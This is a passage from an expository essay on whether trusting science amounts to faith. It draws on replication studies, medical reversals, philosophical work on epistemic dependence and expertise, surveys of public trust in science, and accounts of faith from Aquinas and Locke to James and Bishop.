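It is hard to check whether the 95% test works. Nobody surveyed chemists about phlogiston in 1780 or physicists about mirror images in 1955, so historians have to guess whether those beliefs would have passed. If a claim passes today, we may have to wait decades to find out whether it lasts.

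Researchers have begun to measure agreement among scientists. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that takes about ten seconds to complete. In June 2023, the researchers asked 20,085 scientists to respond to one statement on a five-point scale. A colleague at each scientist's own institution sent the email, to encourage replies. According to Lab News' *Durham points the way for rapid delivery global surveys*, the statement concerned the cause of COVID-19, and 6,807 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries replied.

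Two-thirds of the scientists did not answer, although the response was good for such a large survey. If those who doubt a claim are less willing to say so, the survey will overstate agreement. A general survey also includes many scientists from other fields, whose opinions may themselves rest on trust in experts. By January 2025 the network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers, according to Linköping University (2025), but its organisers were still looking for permanent funding.

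### Repeating single findings

Most research papers report new findings rather than new theories. Other researchers can check a finding with a *replication*, which asks the same question with new data. SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, recently carried out one of the largest sets of replications so far. Its 865 researchers examined nearly 3,900 articles from the social and behavioural sciences, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026).

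The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) explains that SCORE looked separately at reproducibility, robustness and replicability. Roughly, a result is reproducible if repeating the same analysis on the same data produces it again, and robust if other reasonable analyses of those data agree. Only a replication tests whether the result also appears in new data.

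In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) report attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where possible, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. Their samples were large enough that a typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

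Researchers most often count a replication as successful if its result is *statistically significant* and follows the same pattern as the original. A result is conventionally significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. 49% of the papers replicated by this test. The replication found no significant effect for about 40% of the papers, and a significant effect with a different pattern for about 10%.

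The effects were also much smaller, with the typical correlation between the things studied falling from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, and that share fell from about 6% to 1%. A school might reasonably decide that a teaching method with an effect this small was not worth the trouble, even though the replication had technically succeeded.

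Tyner and colleagues used thirteen tests of whether a replication succeeded, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. The most generous test combines the old data with the new, so a strong original result can outweigh a weak replication. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the new estimate's margin of error, so a replication can fail by finding a larger effect. "Half of the findings replicated" is a fair summary, but the figure depends on which test is used.

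Success rates for the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education. These differences could easily be due to chance, since education had only 13 papers. The team drew papers at random but could replicate only those for which it found willing researchers and enough money. Of 1,500 eligible papers, researchers started work on 198 and finished 164. Studies that are cheap to repeat may hold up better or worse than expensive ones.

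Karolinska Institutet's headline overstates the evidence, because a failed replication doesn't show that a finding cannot be replicated. The new study may have missed a real effect by chance or differed from the old one in some way that mattered. Tyner and colleagues ask how to repeat a 2009 study that used President Obama as an example. Researchers could use Obama again or whoever is president now, and the right choice depends on why the original study used him. A successful replication can also mislead if both studies used the same faulty questionnaire.

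Laboratory biology has similar problems. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative had a national network of laboratories repeat experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers. It chose the experiments at random from those that used one of three common methods, such as putting rodents in a raised maze to measure their anxiety. In 2025 it reported valid results for 47 experiments. Between 15% and 45% of them replicated, depending on which of five tests it used, and the original effects were on average about 60% larger than the new ones.

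These figures are similar to older ones. In the best-known earlier project, from 2015, psychologists repeated 100 studies and got a significant result in 36% of them. So many findings fail to replicate partly because journals prefer positive results. In a sample of 200 papers that Tyner and colleagues describe, almost 90% of the reported results were significant. If twenty teams test a useless memory exercise, one will probably get a significant result by luck, and that team is the most likely to publish.

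### When established treatments fail

Dawkins said that medicine based on science cures people. Much of it does, but many accepted treatments have failed in trials. In a 2019 paper, Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 trials from three leading medical journals, all of them randomised (chance decides who gets which treatment). They found 396 *medical reversals*, where a trial showed that something doctors were already doing was no better than an older practice or than doing less. About a third of the reversals involved medication. By area of medicine, the largest group, about a fifth, concerned the heart and blood vessels.

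Many of the 3,000 trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversals, so the 396 reversals don't show that 13% of medicine is useless. An earlier review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, which covered ten years of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, separately counted 363 tests of established practices. Of these, 40% overturned the practice, 38% confirmed it and the rest were inconclusive. Researchers mostly test practices that somebody doubts, and they don't run trials that withhold insulin from diabetic children, so the 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole.

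Doctors can believe in a useless treatment because their patients get better after it. Suppose a man's back pain is severe in one week out of four, at random, and he sees a doctor only in a severe week. She gives him a pill that does nothing. His pain still has a 75% chance of not being severe the following week. If she has a hundred patients like him, about 75 will report an improvement, and she will credit the pill.

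She could find out by tossing a coin for each patient and giving the pill only to those who get heads. About three-quarters of each group would improve, so she would see that the pill made no difference. Patients may also feel better because they expect to, so those who get tails should get a dummy pill that looks the same. Surgeons did something similar in a Finnish trial published in 2013, trimming torn knee cartilage in some patients and only pretending to in others. A year later, both groups had improved by about the same amount.

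Comparing treated and untreated patients is not enough if the two groups were different to begin with. Fahrbach mentions studies in which hormone pills seemed to protect women from heart disease after the menopause. But women who choose to take such pills tend to be healthier and better off than women who don't. In 2002, American researchers reported on a trial of more than 16,000 women who were assigned at random to take the hormones or not. The women who took them had slightly more heart disease than the others.

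The hormone studies are among 49 highly cited clinical studies that John Ioannidis reviewed in 2005. Fahrbach reports that later studies, at least as large and as well controlled, contradicted 16% of the claimed benefits and found weaker effects for another 16%. So even highly cited clinical studies can be wrong, although most of these had not been contradicted.

### What the different rates count

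Someone who wants to criticise science can quote the replication rate, and someone who wants to defend it can quote Mizrahi. The two figures don't conflict, because they describe different things:

| Source | What it counted | How the cases were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi | Entries in modern reference books | At random | 3 of 40 abandoned |
| Tyner and colleagues | Positive findings in social science papers | At random, then by what was feasible | 49% of papers replicated |
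| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | Laboratory experiments | At random, within three methods | 15–45% replicated |
| Ioannidis | Benefits claimed in clinical studies | By number of citations | 16% contradicted, 16% weakened |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Trials that overturned an established practice | All that they found in three journals | 396 reversals |

The cases differ mainly in how much testing they had already been through. Suppose researchers test 1,000 new ideas, 100 of which are true. Each study detects a true effect 80% of the time and, when there is no effect, wrongly reports one 5% of the time. The first round produces 80 true findings and 45 false ones. If journals publish only these, more than a third of what they publish is false.

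Other researchers now repeat all 125 studies. They confirm 64 of the true findings and about two of the false ones, so the replication rate is 53%, close to the SCORE result. Of the findings that have passed both tests, 97% are true, and after a third round the figure is over 99%. So new findings can have a poor replication rate even when claims that have passed several tests have a very good record. Kennedy's demand for replicable science is reasonable for a single new study, but it is also a reason to trust results that many groups have already repeated.

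The calculation is valid only if one study's mistakes don't carry over to the next. If every team uses the same faulty thermometer, repeating the measurement a hundred times won't help. The best-supported theories have passed tests of very different kinds. Perrin, for example, compared more than a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance, using evidence as varied as the blue of the sky and radioactivity. The methods gave roughly the same number, which would be very strange if molecules did not exist.

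*Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* similarly argues that the record of medical research may justify pessimism about that field but gives no reason to distrust science as a whole. A patient who reads that a new supplement halves the risk of dementia should expect the effect to shrink or disappear in later studies, but that is no reason for her to doubt that bacteria cause tuberculosis.

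### Whether finding errors counts for or against science

When a trial overturns a treatment, critics who say the experts were wrong and defenders who say science has corrected itself can both be right. Patients who took hormone pills to protect their hearts relied on their doctors' advice, and the doctors relied on comparisons of poorly matched groups. The reversal counts against that advice and that kind of evidence. But a randomised trial exposed the mistake, so a critic who cites the result is trusting that method, including the induction from the women in the trial to other women.

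Defenders of science can take the idea of self-correction too far. If they count every finding that holds up as a success for science, and every finding that fails as another success because scientists caught the mistake, no result could count against science. The claim that science corrects itself is worth making only if it could turn out to be false. We would have reason to doubt it if doctors generally kept using treatments after good trials had overturned them, or if findings kept failing at the same rate however many failures came to light.

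Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates between papers from 2009 and papers from 2018. Many journals began to ask for larger samples and advance plans only towards the end of that period, so it may be too early to see any benefit from these changes. They think the real problem is overconfidence, and write that "Published and true are not synonyms". By that standard, a field could be healthy even if half of its new findings fail to replicate, as long as its researchers were exploring unlikely ideas and said so.

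Errors also come to light only if somebody looks for them. SCORE completed replications for 164 of its roughly 3,900 papers, or about 4%, and that took years. Scientists have good ways to catch mistakes, but someone who reads about a new finding usually can't assume that anyone has checked it.

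## Surveys and experiments: how people hold scientific beliefs

Few people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have read the studies that show it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed this belief among many that he held without having the evidence himself. He also believed that relativity was correct, though he had struggled with first-year calculus and suspected that he could never follow the evidence.

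Hardwig argued that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that her mole is harmless. She can't judge the mole herself, but she may have good reason to think her doctor can, because he has trained for years and has examined it. Hardwig pointed out that if it were irrational to believe him, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since nobody could keep up with all the evidence.

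He added that the doctor may rely on a pathologist, who relies on a textbook, but the chain has to end with somebody who has evidence about moles. A Christian who believes in the resurrection also relies on a chain of testimony, which runs through priests and scribes to people who, according to the gospels, saw Jesus alive after his death. In both cases, whether the belief is justified depends on what evidence the first people in the chain had and how well anyone has checked what they passed on.

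### Ninety-nine authors

Hardwig's main example was a 1983 physics paper about short-lived "charmed" particles. It had 99 authors, and one of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig how they had done the work. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The physicists then split into five groups and searched more than two million photographs, where they found 47 of the events they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the result had required it.

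Hardwig concluded that scientists are often laypeople within their own fields. He thought that either a physicist can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it, and he left readers to choose between the two.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, accepts that scientists depend on one another but denies that they have to trust one another. In his terms, trusting a colleague means assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, while relying on her means assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitter in this sense, although even Ty Cobb, whose career average is among the highest ever, got a hit in only about 37% of his at-bats. Machery also describes a senior scientist who stopped looking at a junior colleague's original data because his results, which he had made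 up, were so exciting. She could have kept working with him without trusting him by acting on his results while still checking them.

This attitude is sensible toward a new finding in social science, since about half of those tested in the SCORE project failed to replicate. It is not enough for someone boarding a plane, whose safety depends on whether the engineers' efforts succeeded.

### How a novice can choose an expert

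Hardwig thought that a lay patient should not read up on her condition and then make her own diagnosis, which is nearly the opposite of Kennedy's call for citizens to do their own research. She may raise objections, but experts should decide whether they are good ones. Feyerabend had complained about this arrangement. Hardwig did allow her to reject an expert's opinion if she had reason to think the expert was lying, biased or giving in to pressure.

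But a patient who can't follow a doctor's reasoning may not be able to tell whether the doctor is any good. Hardwig suggested asking other doctors, but admitted that this only makes the patient depend on more people. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that she could do better, for instance by finding out who pays an expert. He cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

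She can also ask how many experts agree, but this helps only if they have made up their minds at least partly independently. Suppose she thinks at first that her mole is as likely to be harmless as not, and that any doctor who examines it has an 80% chance of being right, whichever it is. The probability that it is harmless then depends on whether the other doctors examined it or just repeated what the first one said:

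| Doctors who say it is harmless | If each examines it independently | If the others copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 80% |

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers agreeing with him would add no evidence beyond his own opinion. Goldman thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary biologists do, so he would not judge between the two groups by comparing their numbers. A novice can often expect scientists to criticise one another, which makes them partly independent. But scientists in the same field also tend to read the same work and learn from the same teachers, so agreement among a hundred of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent scientists.

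Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of their expertise. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date will be able to see whether it happens. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, a person who knows no astronomy has good evidence that they know something she doesn't.

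Dawkins's list of successes is therefore much more useful here than it was against Hume, because people who already reason by induction can use it to decide whom to believe about aircraft. It helps less with questions whose answers outsiders can never check, such as what happened in the first second of the universe. Outsiders then have to assume that physicists who are right about eclipses and microwave ovens have used similarly careful methods to study these questions.

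### Germs, angels and electrons

Goldman describes evidence that people could use to choose an expert, but many start relying on testimony long before they could use such evidence. Lane and Harris (2014) point out that children and adults believe in things that contradict their own intuitions and perceptions, including invisible germs, a spherical earth, all-knowing gods and souls that outlive the body.

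In 2006, Paul Harris and colleagues asked five- and six-year-olds about germs, oxygen, God, Santa Claus and the Tooth Fairy. The children were more confident that germs and oxygen exist than that God or Santa Claus does, and they thought more people believed in germs and oxygen. But they gave similar kinds of reasons for both sets of beliefs. One child said that germs exist because animals can have them, and another said that the Tooth Fairy exists because she visits when you lose a tooth.

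The psychologist Andrew Shtulman compared students' beliefs in a similar way, in *Epistemic Similarities Between Students' Scientific and Supernatural Beliefs* (2013). He gave a questionnaire to 140 undergraduates at Harvard University and Occidental College. It covered six scientific topics, such as electrons, genes and evolution, and twelve supernatural ones, such as God, ghosts and karma. On average, the students believed in 5.9 of the scientific things and 6.1 of the supernatural ones. Shtulman asked them why they believed in each, and sorted their answers:

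| Main reason | Scientific beliefs | Supernatural beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 29% | 13% |
| Authority, teaching or a wider set of beliefs | 53% | 41% |
| Intuition, wishes or personal experience | 17% | 31% |
| No real reason | 1% | 14% |

Students most often justified both scientific and supernatural beliefs by appealing to another source. One believed in black holes because "I trust my physics teacher Mr. Murray", and another believed in hell because it is in the Bible. Students cited evidence more often for scientific beliefs, but the difference was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. The difference in confidence was almost three times as large, with average ratings of 6.4 out of 7 for scientific beliefs and 5.2 for supernatural ones.

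The students were more confident in beliefs they thought other people shared. For example, they estimated that fewer Americans accept black holes than electrons, and they were less sure of black holes themselves. Students who believed in God were about as sure of God as of black holes. Shtulman concluded that confidence was not linked to the ability to cite evidence. This is slightly too strong for the scientific beliefs, because students cited evidence seven percentage points more often for things they were completely sure of, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. He also acknowledged that he could not tell whether seeing agreement makes people confident or confident people assume that others agree.

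He also asked what might change their minds. They answered "nothing" for 21% of their scientific beliefs and 30% of their supernatural ones, and more than half of the participants gave that answer for at least one scientific belief. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that openness to revision separates science from religion, though answering "nothing" seems less dogmatic for some beliefs than for others. For example, someone who has seen an X-ray of her own broken wrist might struggle to imagine what could persuade her that X-rays don't exist.

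Shtulman's results are good evidence for part of the comparison with religion. Many students had come to believe in electrons in much the same way as others had come to believe in angels, and could say little more in defence of their belief. He also argues that many of them treat all claims as on an equal footing. But they were much more confident of the scientific claims, and people are likely to answer the question "Why do you believe this?" by saying where they learned it. His sample was also small and came from two selective American colleges.

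His categories don't show whether a belief is justified, either. "My physics teacher told me" and "it's in the Bible" both count as deference, but what the teacher says traces back to experiments that other physicists have repeated. A student may have such a teacher by luck and not know why the teacher's claims are reliable. On Van Cleve's view of reliable methods, her belief could still be justified. On a stricter view, she would need some of the evidence Goldman describes. She might well have it, since she knows that people who understand electrons can build a phone.

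Parents, like teachers, influence people's scientific views. *Social learning of scientific and religious views* describes a study in which participants in Australia and Malaysia discussed who had influenced their opinions. Among Australians, 75% mentioned only their parents as an influence on their scientific views, compared with 55% for their religious views. In Malaysia the figures were 70% and 75%. These results contradict the stereotype, in both countries, that people get religion from their parents but find out about science for themselves.

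### Nonsense from a scientist

If people defer to scientists, they may accept nonsense from them. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) tested this with 10,195 people in 24 countries. They wrote impressive-sounding but meaningless passages and attributed them at random to a scientist or a spiritual guru. Participants rated each passage's credibility on a seven-point scale.

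Participants rated the same sort of nonsense 0.70 points higher when it came from the scientist. The scientist did better in every country. Very religious people also gave the scientist more credit on average, though by less, whereas the researchers had expected them to prefer the guru. The gap shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity, so it was about 0.91 for someone one standard deviation below average and 0.49 for someone one above. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, religious participants tended to find significance in what both speakers said.

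The experiment shows that a scientist's name can make people think better of a statement they can't evaluate. This resembles the reverence Feyerabend complained about, but it need not be unreasonable. If scientists usually make sense, a baffling remark is more likely to mean something when it comes from a scientist, and the participants had no reason to suspect that psychologists had made it up. The guru was also a poor stand-in for a religious authority, since a Catholic who distrusts gurus may trust her bishop. Hoogeveen and colleagues chose him so they could use the same character in every country.

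In an experiment in *You Understand, So I Understand*, participants who learned that experts understood a new scientific finding rated their own understanding higher, even though nobody had explained the finding to them. They also became more inclined to believe it. The effect was stronger when the report came from a local newspaper than from an academic journal, perhaps because people already assume that somebody understands what is in a journal.

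This kind of deference can lead people to believe false claims. In 2021, Thomas O'Brien and colleagues reported four experiments in which about 2,000 Americans read false claims about an invented virus or genetically modified food, some with scientific references and some without. People who trusted science were more likely to believe the claims when they came with references. Reminding participants to evaluate claims critically made them less likely to believe the false claims, but reminding them to trust science did not.

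O'Brien's results are the strongest evidence here that trust in science can work like faith in anything that looks scientific, so they count against telling people to trust science in general. They are not a reason to stop relying on scientists who have done the work. Fake science is persuasive because real science is worth trusting, and people who learn to recognize the fakes can keep relying on real science.

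### Comfort, mystery and make-believe

We can also compare science and religion by asking what belief in each does for people. In 2013, Miguel Farias and colleagues asked 100 rowers how strongly they agreed with statements about science, such as that it is the most valuable part of human culture. Those about to race agreed more strongly than those about to train. In a second experiment, 60 people wrote about either their own death or dental pain, and those who wrote about death then expressed more belief in science.

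The researchers suggested that science can comfort non-religious people as religion comforts believers. They may be right, but both samples were small, and rowers facing a race may have differed from the others in other ways. Experiments on thoughts of death also have a poor record of replication. In 2022, Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories had tried and failed to reproduce a classic effect of such thoughts on how people defend their country's values.

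The effect, if it is real, is on how much people value science, not on whether they believe any particular theory. And a belief is not false or unjustified just because people find it comforting.

Emily Liquin, Emlen Metz and Tania Lombrozo found a clearer difference in 2020. They asked people about scientific questions, such as why the earth goes round the sun, and religious ones, such as why God exists. Participants thought the scientific questions needed an explanation more, and that "it's a mystery" was a worse answer to a scientific question than to a religious one. Religious believers made the same distinction. People therefore seem to hold science to a standard they don't apply to religion, which we wouldn't expect if they treated science as another religion. This also helps explain why Davies found his colleagues' answer about the laws of physics so disappointing.

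The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks the difference goes deeper. He distinguishes *factual belief* from *religious credence*, which he compares to the attitude of someone playing make-believe. A woman who factually believes that a shop closes on Sundays relies on that belief whenever it matters, can't choose to stop holding it, and gives it up if she finds the shop open on a Sunday. Religious credence, in his view, is partly voluntary, guides people mainly in religious settings and is much less sensitive to evidence. Larisa Heiphetz, Casey Landers and Van Leeuwen found that Americans prefer to say they "think" an ordinary factual claim is true but "believe" a religious one. In 2021, Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann reported a similar pattern in Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu.

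If he is right, most scientific beliefs are a different kind of attitude from religious ones. A patient who takes an antibiotic on Monday still believes in bacteria on Tuesday. But the two attitudes may not divide exactly between science and religion. Someone who puts up a sign saying she trusts science may be showing which side she is on, as people do with religious symbols. Shtulman's students also often said that no evidence could change their scientific beliefs.

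Critics doubt Van Leeuwen's account of religious belief. Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne, the biologist who replied to Davies, argued in 2016 that many believers mean exactly what they say. Some parents, for example, have prayed over a dying child instead of calling a doctor, which is hard to explain as make-believe. Neil Levy objected that ordinary factual beliefs can also guide people in one setting and not in another. The evidence from language has other possible explanations, since people may say "I believe" simply because they know others disagree.

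Boudry and Coyne make the stronger case about those parents, though Van Leeuwen may still be right about many churchgoers. If some people believe in miraculous healing in the same way that others believe in penicillin, then the attitude can't be what makes one belief reasonable and the other not. Penicillin has done well in controlled trials, which is a fact about the drug rather than anyone's state of mind.

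### What the public trusts

Large surveys find moderately high trust in scientists and don't support the idea that the public has turned against them. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They asked twelve questions about scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness, and combined the answers into a trust score from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62, and no country had a low score overall.

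While 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57% thought most of them were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. Three-quarters agreed that scientific methods are the best way to find out whether something is true. The correlation between trust in the methods and trust in scientists was 0.47, so differences in one accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in the other. Many people evidently separate the method from the experts, as Kennedy does when he urges them to trust the science but not the scientists' word.

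More religious people trusted scientists slightly more. The link was tiny, at about 0.04 points on the five-point scale for each standard deviation of religiosity, and it varied between countries. It was positive in Türkiye, Bangladesh and Malaysia, for instance, whereas earlier studies in the United States had found that religious people had more negative attitudes to science. The overall result counts against the idea that science and religion are rival faiths and people have to choose between them. It doesn't show that the two kinds of trust are different, since someone who tends to defer to authorities may defer to both scientific and religious ones. In Shtulman's study, students who appealed to authority for their scientific beliefs were a little more likely to do so for their supernatural ones.

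People who say they distrust science still accept much of it. Pfänder, Kerzreho and Mercier (2025), in *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the US*, asked 782 Americans questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, then gave them the scientific answer and asked whether they accepted it. Participants accepted 95.1% of the answers. Even those who said they had no trust in science accepted 87.3%, and those who fully endorsed the flat-earth theory accepted 87.2%.

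Committed atheists would probably accept far less than 87% of a catechism. Pfänder and colleagues conclude that people reject particular scientific claims that they have some motive to reject, rather than science as a whole. That fits the results well, though nobody has to give anything up to agree that electrons are small. Hamilton (2025) found much lower agreement in a survey of over 1,000 Americans. Only 40% to 75% agreed with each of several basic scientific facts, such as that the earth orbits the sun, and many of the rest were unsure. Agreement was probably higher in the study by Pfänder and colleagues partly because it gave participants the right answer first, so they could take scientists' word for it. The study is therefore better evidence of how readily people defer to scientists than of how much they know.

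Britons doubt the scientific information they hear more than they doubt scientists. Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, cites a UK survey published in January 2026 in which only 40% thought this information is "generally true". Scientific American's *'Staggering' number of people believe unproven claims about vaccines, raw milk, and more* describes a UK survey in which nearly 40% agreed that there is now too much information to know what is true about science. The same article reports that 77% of American adults in 2025 had confidence in scientists to act in the public interest.

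These answers are compatible. A woman who reads on Monday that coffee prevents dementia and on Friday that coffee causes it has good reason to doubt the news, whatever she thinks of her doctor. In *Why do some people who trust in science also believe in scientific conspiracy theories?*, D'Errico and Yasseri (2026) suggest that researchers ask which sources people trust, not just how much they trust science. A man who believes a retired doctor's videos about vaccines may sincerely say he trusts science, because he thinks the doctor is the one doing science.

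None of these surveys shows whether the public's trust is justified. Scientists would be equally reliable whether 95% or 20% of people trusted them. Cologna and colleagues say that low trust may sometimes be warranted, for example among groups on whom scientists have carried out unethical experiments.

### What scientists think of their own theories

In 2020, James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén reported a survey on scientific realism, roughly the view that our best scientific theories are true. They surveyed 1,798 researchers in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science. Natural scientists tended to be more realist than social scientists or historians and philosophers of science. Surprisingly, researchers were no less likely to be realists if they accepted the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's theories are probably false because many successful past theories turned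 out to be false.

In a 2024 study, Céline Henne, Hannah Tomczyk and Christoph Sperber surveyed 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of physics about scientific realism. On average the physicists leaned towards realism, slightly more than the philosophers did. Their answers fell into five groups: three were versions of realism, one treated theories as tools for making predictions, and one was undecided or inconsistent. Senior physicists were a little more realist, perhaps because experience had convinced them or because people grow attached to theories they have worked on for decades.

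A majority vote of physicists is weak evidence for realism. Physicists know the evidence for electrons better than anyone, but their training doesn't settle van Fraassen's doubts about what that evidence shows. The survey is better evidence of what the profession requires of its members. A physicist who thinks of electrons as a useful fiction can run the same experiments and publish in the same journals as a colleague who thinks they are real, while a priest who said the same about God would find it harder to keep his post in most churches.

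## Conceptual analysis: whether reliance on science meets definitions of faith

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith*, philosophers disagree even about whether religious faith is a feeling, a belief or something people do. Whether relying on science is a form of faith therefore depends on whose account you use. It can also depend on whether a person is relying on induction, a theory or an expert.

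Suppose a mother takes her one-year-old daughter to the doctor for a measles vaccination. She takes the doctor's word that the vaccine is safe. She accepts the theory that a weakened virus prepares the body to fight the real one. She also reasons by induction that the vaccine will protect her daughter because it has protected other children.

### Belief, authority and trust

On the simplest account, faith is firm belief in religious claims, such as that God exists and cares about us. The mother's beliefs about vaccines are not religious, so they are not faith in this sense. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that firm belief in a scientific theory fails this test only because of its subject. The mother could believe in antibodies as firmly as her neighbour believes in angels, and for no better reasons, yet only the neighbour would have faith. Using this account to show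 that science is not a faith therefore settles the question by definition.

Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century and John Locke in the seventeenth thought faith also depends on why a person believes. Aquinas placed faith midway between knowledge and opinion. The believer is as sure as someone who knows, but he can't see for himself that the claim is true and accepts it because God has revealed it. Locke defined faith as accepting a claim on the credit of whoever proposes it, "as coming from God". The mother doesn't think her doctor speaks for God, so she doesn't have faith in this sense either.

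Some philosophers define faith without mentioning God. In *Reason and Faith*, Buchak describes definitions that count any belief based on testimony as faith. By that standard, the mother has faith in what her doctor tells her, and also in the theory of vaccination if she learned it from a teacher. An immunologist who has measured antibodies in vaccinated children needs less faith of this kind, though she depends on colleagues for much else. Induction doesn't qualify because nobody learns it from testimony. Babies expect familiar things to happen again before they can understand speech.

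Locke thought people should use reason to check that a supposed revelation really came from God before accepting what they could not work out for themselves. Goldman gives patients similar advice about doctors. The main difference is that defenders of revelation have usually offered reports of miracles as credentials, whereas the mother can find out how many vaccinated children later caught measles. She should also remember that doctors make mistakes, while Locke's believer need not worry about error once he is sure that God has spoken.

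In *Book talk* (2015), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, Coyne writes that scientists constantly check each other's work, but clerics have no reliable way to verify what other clerics say. He asks readers to imagine an imam ruling on whether the Pope is right. This is a little unfair, because clerics of the same church do correct one another. But they check claims against scripture or doctrine, so someone who doubts the scripture won't learn much from the result.

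Other philosophers think faith is mainly a kind of trust. Annette Baier described trust as accepting that someone could harm you through ill will, without expecting them to. The mother trusts her doctor in this sense, since a dishonest doctor could hide a risk from her. She can't trust induction or the theory of vaccination in the same way. If nature suddenly changed or the theory proved false, that would be a misfortune, but nobody would have betrayed her. On this account, Kennedy's complaint about trusting experts concerns the part of science that most resembles faith.

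Trust can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone in mortal danger who trusts unlikely rescuers because there are no others. It also distinguishes trusting people from trusting God. When we trust a person, we usually get evidence about them later, and we should normally stop trusting them if it is bad. Many philosophers think that no evidence will ever settle whether God exists, so a believer may have to keep renewing her trust indefinitely without it. Trusting doctors is much more like trusting other people than trusting God. After the hormone trial of 2002, for example, patients had good reason to stop believing doctors who recommended the pills to protect the heart.

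### Venturing beyond the evidence

In an 1896 lecture, "The Will to Believe", the American philosopher William James answered Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence. He argued that people may sometimes believe more than the evidence supports, provided the evidence can't decide the question and they face a "genuine option". Such a choice is living (each side seems believable to them), forced (they can't avoid choosing) and momentous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* gives the example of a lost hiker who will probably die unless she jumps a wide crevice. She thinks she has about an even chance of making it, and she can't wait for better evidence.

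Bishop (2022), in *Reasonable faith and reasonable fideism*, develops James's idea into a venture account of faith, in which faith is practical commitment that goes beyond what the evidence supports. A person can't just decide to believe something, but she can decide to treat it as true when working out how to live. Bishop argues that Christians do this when they commit to a whole view of reality that publicly available evidence doesn't require anyone to accept.

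The mother's choice is momentous, and it is forced because staying at home is also a choice. But evidence has settled that measles vaccines work. Two doses protect about 97% of children. Her decision is therefore not a venture in Bishop's sense. Neither is her acceptance of the theory, because immunologists can test its predictions.

Musgrave admitted that no observation could favour the truth of a theory over its empirical adequacy, so a scientific realist who believes in electrons may be going beyond what evidence can settle. But whether to be a realist is hardly a momentous choice, because a microwave oven heats food whether or not its owner believes in the electric field.

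Induction comes closest to a venture because of what Bishop calls *framing principles*, which Buchak explains as principles about what counts as evidence for what. A woman who thinks God inspired the Bible will treat its statements as strong evidence, while her brother treats them as the opinions of ancient writers. More quotations won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what a quotation shows. Bishop thinks independent evidence can't settle the most basic framing principles, since people need them to weigh any evidence.

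"Observed cases are evidence about unobserved ones" seems to be a framing principle. Anyone who draws a conclusion about tomorrow from the past record of induction has already accepted it. Framing principles resemble Wittgenstein's hinges, but Bishop is more interested in when people may choose them. Drawing on his work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that science may require commitments that it could not confirm even in principle.

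Bishop's clearest example is *scientific naturalism*, the view that reality contains nothing beyond what a completed natural science could describe. He argues that no experiment could confirm this view and that it isn't the default either, so naturalists are making a venture of their own. He may well be right, but scientists don't have to be naturalists. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and he and an atheist colleague could use the same equations and telescopes. So Bishop's argument is a good reply to someone who says science has ruled out God, but it doesn't show that relying on science is a faith.

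Bishop is more cautious about assumptions that everybody makes. He says we might regard belief in an external world and in other minds as a kind of faith, but one we have by nature and can't give up in practice. Induction seems to belong with these beliefs. James's test would exclude it, because counter-induction isn't a living option for anyone. People can't stop expecting the floor to hold them, though they can become Christians or leave the church.

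Bishop's account gives creationists little support. He holds that a faith venture must go beyond the evidence but never against it, and must be consistent with sound moral values. Evidence can settle the age of the earth, so his account does not allow anyone to take it on faith that the earth is six thousand years old. McKaughan and Howard-Snyder (2023), in *Theorizing about Christian faith in God with John Bishop*, raise concerns about his account and propose a modified version.

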